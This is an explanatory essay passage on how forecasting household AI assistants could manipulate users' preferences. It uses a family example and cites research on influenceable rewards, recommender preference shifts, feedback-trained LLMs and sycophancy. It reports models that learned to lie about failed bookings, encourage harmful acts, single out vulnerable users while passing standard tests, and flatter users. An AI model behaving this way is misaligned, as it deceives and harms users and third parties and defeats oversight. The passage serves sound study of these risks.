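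Hard limits work best when they apply to what the assistant does. It can check whether a message mentions Ben's work before sending it, without predicting how anyone will react. A limit on outcomes depends on an accurate forecast. A rule against any plan that leaves someone below 3 would leave only the "another weekend" option in the first table, but if the assistant had wrongly predicted a 5 for Ben, accepting would also pass. DSWM's filter for predicted harms has the same weakness. A limit on outcomes can also be too strict. Requiring zero risk of hurting Ana's mother would rule out every possible reply, and not replying as well.

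Another protection is to prefer actions that the assistant can undo. Suppose a non-refundable ticket for her mother costs £40 and a refundable one costs £46. If the probability that she can't travel is $q$, the refundable ticket costs less on average when

$$46(1-q) < 40,$$

which means when $q$ is above about 13%. The assistant may know of reasons to cancel that add up to only 8%. But if one in five of her past trips fell through, often for reasons nobody had predicted, it should buy the refundable ticket.

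A message is much harder to undo than a calendar entry. The assistant can delete the entry and leave the calendar as it was, but Ana's mother will remember an invitation even if the assistant withdraws it. REVOIR found that acting first and accepting corrections later can be just as good, but that finding applies to mistakes the user can fix easily, such as those in a draft that only Ana sees, and not to a message to her mother. A forecast can also remove a useful delay. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) warns that a program that confidently picks the wrong action can lead an agent into harm that it might have noticed by trying things out first.

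The assistant can also penalise *side effects*, which are changes that nobody asked for. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

$$V(a) - \lambda D(a),$$

where $V(a)$ is the expected value, $D(a)$ measures the side effects and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one plan for the family lunch has an expected value of 80 but moves Ben's dentist appointment and cancels a food delivery. Another is worth 76 and changes nothing else. With a penalty of 3 for each side effect, the first plan scores 74 and loses. The assistant doesn't need to know why Ben chose that appointment, only that Ana didn't ask to move it.

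To count side effects, the assistant has to decide what to compare the result with. If it uses the situation before it acted, it will also count changes other people make, so it might try to stop Ana's mother from changing her own plans. If it uses what would have happened without its action, it needs another forecast, which may leave out the same things as the first. The penalty also applies equally to good and bad surprises unless someone lists which changes are welcome.

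### Caution has costs too

Each of these protections can make the assistant less useful. Suppose ten family plans each have a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20. Each plan is worth 7 points on average, so an assistant that rejects any plan with more than a 5% chance of going badly would reject all ten and give up an average of 70 points in total. It also never learns that it was too cautious, because nobody rates the plans it rejected.

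An assistant can also ask too much. In the household tests, REVOIR satisfied more preferences than an assistant that always asked. Delay makes asking less worthwhile. If Ben takes two days to answer and the cheap train tickets sell out, the deduction for asking him might be 3 points instead of 1. Asking would then be worth 14 points, and accepting at once would be better.

Doing nothing is also an action, and it can cause harm that a side-effect penalty misses, such as leaving Ana's mother without a reply. If the assistant measures side effects against what would happen if it did nothing, the penalty for doing nothing is zero by definition, however badly it turns out. The assistant then has to count that harm in $V(a)$, through the scores for Ana, her mother and Ben.

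Caution can also favour one person. If the assistant never suggests a visit unless it is nearly certain that Ben won't mind, Ana's mother will rarely come. Ben's comfort will then count for far more than Ana's or her mother's, although nobody decided that it should.

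## What happens when predicted satisfaction becomes the goal

The rules for choosing an action treat Ana's and Ben's preferences as fixed, and the assistant looks for the action that best satisfies those preferences. But the assistant can change what Ana and Ben want through what it suggests, repeats and leaves out. If it always takes the action with the highest predicted satisfaction, it may therefore score better by changing what its users want than by serving the preferences they already have.

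### How changing a person can beat serving them

Suppose Ana likes her mother to stay about once a month. Visits are hard to arrange and some fall through, so the assistant predicts that Ana will rate a month 60 out of 100 if it tries to arrange a visit. She would rate a quiet month without her mother at only 20. But the assistant could spend that quiet month reminding her of the arguments and late trains of past visits. It predicts that she would then stop missing her mother and rate later quiet months, which are easy to arrange, at 75.

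The comparison goes wrong in three steps:

1. The forecast includes Ana's future preferences, because a social world model predicts changes in what people want.
2. Some actions make those preferences easier to satisfy.
3. The comparison scores each month by the preferences Ana will have by then, so it counts the change in her as a gain.

Over $n$ months, arranging visits earns $60n$ points, and turning Ana against visits earns $20 + 75(n-1)$. Arranging visits scores higher for the first three months, but by the fourth month turning her against them has the higher total, and after a year the totals are 720 and 845. An assistant that maximizes points over a year would therefore turn Ana against visits, even if nobody gave it the aim of separating her from her mother.

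Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such cases mathematically. They let the reward function $R_\theta$, which scores each step, depend on the person's cognitive state $\theta$, meaning their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant in the example maximises what they call real-time reward,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

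where $H$ is the horizon and $\theta_t$ is the person's state at step $t$. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at 100. Converting him pays off from the third step.

The equations can't show whether a change is good or bad. A child who hates the first piano lesson and later loves playing would fit the same pattern as Bob. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable.

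A shorter horizon would protect Ana here, since turning her against visits brings no net gain in predicted satisfaction within three months. But it can encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait, which raises a reader's engagement today but lowers their trust later. A system would avoid clickbait only if its horizon were long enough to include the lost trust.

### Early work on recommender systems

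Researchers studied this problem in recommender systems, which suggest things to read or watch, before they studied it in assistants. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed that, before deploying a new recommender, designers predict the *preference shifts* it would cause, meaning changes in what its users want.

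Their method trains a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model estimates each user's tastes and simulates how those tastes would develop with a different recommender. The researchers then compare the result with two reference points they consider fairly safe: the user's initial tastes and the "natural" shift, which they approximate by simulating a recommender that shows items at random.

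The experiments used only simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's tastes directly. By design, simulated users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The table compares three recommenders. A "short-sighted" recommender considers only the next choice, and the penalty lowers a recommender's score when users would have liked the items less with either set of reference tastes.

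| Tastes used to score the chosen items | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty had the highest engagement and pushed users' tastes towards a single point. Judged by their initial tastes, the items users ended up choosing had about zero value to them. Adding the penalty lowered engagement by 2.2 points and largely prevented this. That success was partly to be expected, because the penalised recommender was trained on the same three scores the researchers used to judge it.

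Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders using only the learned model of users. For the recommender without a penalty, the model predicted a total of 7.17 on the three scores, but the true total was 3.36. For the one with a penalty, it predicted 15.15 and the true total was 15.52. The model therefore greatly overestimated the total for the recommender that changed people most. It still ranked the two correctly, but a household assistant comparing closer options might rank them wrongly.

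### Language models trained on their users' ratings

A language model can learn to influence people without making any explicit forecast. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes repeatedly training a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, another language model supplied the ratings, and training made well-rated behaviour more likely. The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics, with about 128,000 different starting points.

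Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had shown almost none in most of these settings. The trained model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and it agreed with extreme political opinions. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed without users seeing the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk them out of the trip, such as by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Ana's assistant could do the same if it failed to change her mother's ticket, and a doubtful remark about the weather would look like ordinary advice.

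A model trained to satisfy users can learn to harm a few of them even when most people give sensible ratings. Williams and colleagues tested this by making only 2% of the users in the personal-problem conversations vulnerable, meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while it behaved well with the other 98%.

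A simple calculation shows why such behaviour is hard to notice. If manipulation raises a vulnerable user's average rating from 0.6 to 0.9, it raises the average for all users by

$$0.02 \times 0.3 = 0.006.$$

Training still rewards treating vulnerable users differently, because the model loses no reward by treating the other users properly. But a developer watching average satisfaction would see almost no change. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model's scores on these tests matched the original model's.

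Two safeguards had limited success. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the personal-problem conversations but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. For the second safeguard, GPT-4o-mini removed harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking.

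These results come from simulated users and fairly small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Real people's ratings might be harder to exploit. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of models trained to win over simulated audiences, points out that people have outside knowledge and can punish invented claims. Ana could catch a false claim about a train by looking it up, but a misleading account of how Ben feels would be much harder for her to catch.

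### Flattery in newer models

Ratings from a live product show some of the same problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of developing chat models for public use, reports that models that predict user ratings were unsuitable as a direct training goal. Users often gave a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it, so the rating model scored long answers higher than questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common. The developers therefore used predicted ratings only as one of several scores for ranking possible answers.

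Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how flattery affects people. They first gave 11 models questions about personal problems, including 2,000 Reddit posts in which the poster had behaved badly, according to the Reddit community. On average, the models said the poster wasn't at fault in 51% of these cases.

The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI over eight rounds. Half, chosen at random, talked to a flattering version that approved of people's actions about as often as commercial models did. The others talked to a more critical version. The table shows how the flattering version changed average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

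| What participants rated | Difference with the flattering AI |
|---|---|
| How right they had been in the conflict | 1.04 points higher (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 0.49 points lower (10%) |
| Quality of the AI's answers | 0.46 points higher (9%) |

People also trusted the flattering version more and were more willing to use it again. Its answers mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. If Ana accepts a visit without asking Ben and they quarrel about it, she might be happiest to read that she did nothing wrong. An assistant that told her this would get a good rating, and Ben would be less likely to get an apology.

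In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, and reported that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The experiments are strong evidence that people may prefer advice that makes them less willing to repair a relationship, but they measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. The live test also compared two versions of an AI, so it doesn't show what people would have thought without one. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may flatter less.

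Flattery mainly changes what people believe about themselves, and none of these studies followed users long enough to see whether their lasting preferences changed. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which supports personalised models, warns that they could gradually shift users' preferences in profitable directions. It calls this "preference laundering", because the system would appear to follow wishes it had produced. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve people's well-being, traces part of the problem to ratings collected within a single conversation. These ratings reward whatever feels supportive in the moment, and companies have commercial reasons to keep using them.

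### Whose preferences should judge the change?

One possible remedy is to judge every outcome by a fixed set of preferences, so that the assistant gains nothing by making Ana easier to please. The table applies several versions of this idea to her year. It assumes that she would have kept missing her mother without an assistant.

| Preferences used to score all twelve months | Arrange visits | Turn Ana against visits |
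|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the time | 720 | 845 |
| Her present ones | 720 | 240 |
| Those she has after the year | 720 | 900 |
| Those she would have had without the assistant | 720 | 240 |

**Present preferences** give the right answer here, but relying on them can keep people in views they would otherwise outgrow. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper describes a therapy chatbot whose user currently approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. If the chatbot followed his present preferences, it would encourage those habits. Present preferences can even favour changing someone for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he would hate being one. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

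**Later judgement** would let Derek change his mind. Hindsight ratings, such as those in RLHS, also work for a customer who still wants the same television. But after a year of discouraging reminders, Ana no longer wants the same things, and she may honestly say she prefers her quiet weekends. This standard therefore gives the assistant a stronger reason to change her than the original rule did.

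A more demanding version would ask for her considered judgement, after she has seen which memories the assistant brought up and which it left out. This would expose influence that depends on concealment, and she might be angry and ring her mother. But she might also read the whole record and still be glad that the visits stopped. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a woman named Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than helping her eat well. She ends up truly content with fast food, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start. More reflection by the later Alice may not settle whether the assistant should have served her or her earlier self.

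**Comparing with what would have happened without the assistant** allows for ordinary changes of mind. But suppose Ana and her mother were already drifting apart, and Ana would have stopped missing her within the year anyway. Quiet weekends would score well by this standard, and an assistant that helped the two become close again would get little credit. Carroll and colleagues could simulate a random recommender in 2022, but the comparison also can't be observed for Ana, because after two years of daily use nobody knows what she would have wanted if she had never had an assistant.

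The assistant could instead avoid changing users' preferences at all. In most of the 2024 paper's examples, only a system that did nothing could meet this requirement.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a test that allows some influence. They call a way of acting *unambiguously desirable* if every possible version of the person would consider it at least as good as having no assistant. Helping Ana raise difficult subjects with Ben more calmly might pass, because she would probably welcome it whatever she came to think of the visits. Turning her against her mother would fail, because the present Ana objects. However, the test gives every possible version a veto. If Ben could become someone who can't bear guests, that version of him could block a family lunch that the present Ben would enjoy. In the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the only option that passes is to do nothing.

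The paper compares eight standards and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. An assistant could still use several of them as warnings. Ana's present and later preferences favor opposite actions, which is a good reason to tell her about the choice before anything changes. She may want to change, and if she asks for help worrying less about her mother, the assistant can give it without having steered her toward that change.

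Asking doesn't settle what the assistant should do if she later takes the request back, as Alice did. Asking also works only if the assistant describes the choice fairly. Banning false statements wouldn't be enough, because every unpleasant memory the assistant mentioned could be true. Someone would have to check which memories it left out.

### People who never chose the assistant

Ana can at least change her assistant's settings or stop using it. Her mother can't, but its forecasts affect her too. Suppose the assistant considers two messages about moving a visit. A plain request has a 70% chance of getting her agreement. A message that makes her feel guilty about Ben's workload has a 90% chance, but her own experience would fall from 60 to 20. If her agreement is worth 100 to Ana and the mother's experience has a weight of $w$, the plain request scores higher only when

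$$70 + 60w > 90 + 20w,$$

which requires $w$ to be above one half. An assistant that cares only about Ana's satisfaction would send the guilt-inducing message. Over several months, it could also discourage the mother from asking to visit, which is the same kind of preference shift in someone who never agreed to have an assistant.

Current methods can be used in this one-sided way. In Foresee and Act, Zhou and colleagues instruct the agent to use the other person's predicted mental state to better achieve its own goal. They warn that better social reasoning could aid manipulation and deception, and describe their system as a research tool. Pham and colleagues say that DSWM's filters for predicted harms are not safety mechanisms.

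Better forecasts about Ana's mother also require information about her. When Ana connects her mail, the assistant gets years of messages that her mother wrote to Ana alone. It may infer from them that her mother is lonely, ill or short of money. Ana can agree to share her own half of the correspondence, but it is much less clear that she can agree for her mother. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that recording people's mental states raises privacy concerns. They add that writing the assumptions down makes them easier to inspect but doesn't prevent harm. Inspection may itself harm Ana's mother, because Ana could read in the record that her mother is afraid of living alone.

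Pham and colleagues set three conditions for using such models with people: disclosure, consent and regard for the other person's interests. These are harder to meet in a family than in an experiment. If the message says only that an assistant helped with it, she won't know that the assistant compared several drafts by predicting her reaction to each. Her consent also means little if refusing would make it harder to reach her daughter. For the family lunch, the assistant would need permission from six relatives, some of whom appear in one another's messages.

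The assistant could reduce the problem by using less information. To choose a date, it needs to know when Ana's mother is free, which it can ask her, but it doesn't need a profile of her fears. Pohl and colleagues found that a person's current opinion matters more than their personal details. If that also holds for families, collecting everything about a third party may bring little benefit in return for the loss of privacy.

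An obvious reply is that people anticipate and influence one another all the time. Zhou and colleagues observe that humans get through social life by simulating what others think. When Ana writes to her mother, she imagines how different wordings will sound and picks the kindest, and nobody thinks she needs permission. Carroll and colleagues note that people usually help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of changing preferences. Planned messages needn't feel manipulative either, since people who talked to GDP-Zero rated it less manipulative than the ordinary chatbot.

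This reply shows that prediction isn't wrong in itself, but an assistant differs from Ana in two important ways. Her mother knows Ana well enough to guess what she is up to and reproach her for it. She can't do the same with a program that has read all her messages and tested several drafts on a simulation of her. What Ana learns about persuading her mother also stays with Ana. An essay written in 2023 and published by Imagining the Digital Future warns that companies will learn from their assistants which phrases, tones and timings persuade people, and that sponsors will pay to use this knowledge. The essay offers no evidence that companies already do this, but Ana's mother would have no way to find out if they did.

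Ana could ask herself whether she would mind if her mother read the assistant's reason for choosing a message. If the assistant mentioned Ben's deadline so that her mother wouldn't feel unwelcome, the reason would probably cause no offence, provided Ben agreed to share it. Her mother would be offended to read that the assistant mentioned it because she gives in when she feels guilty.
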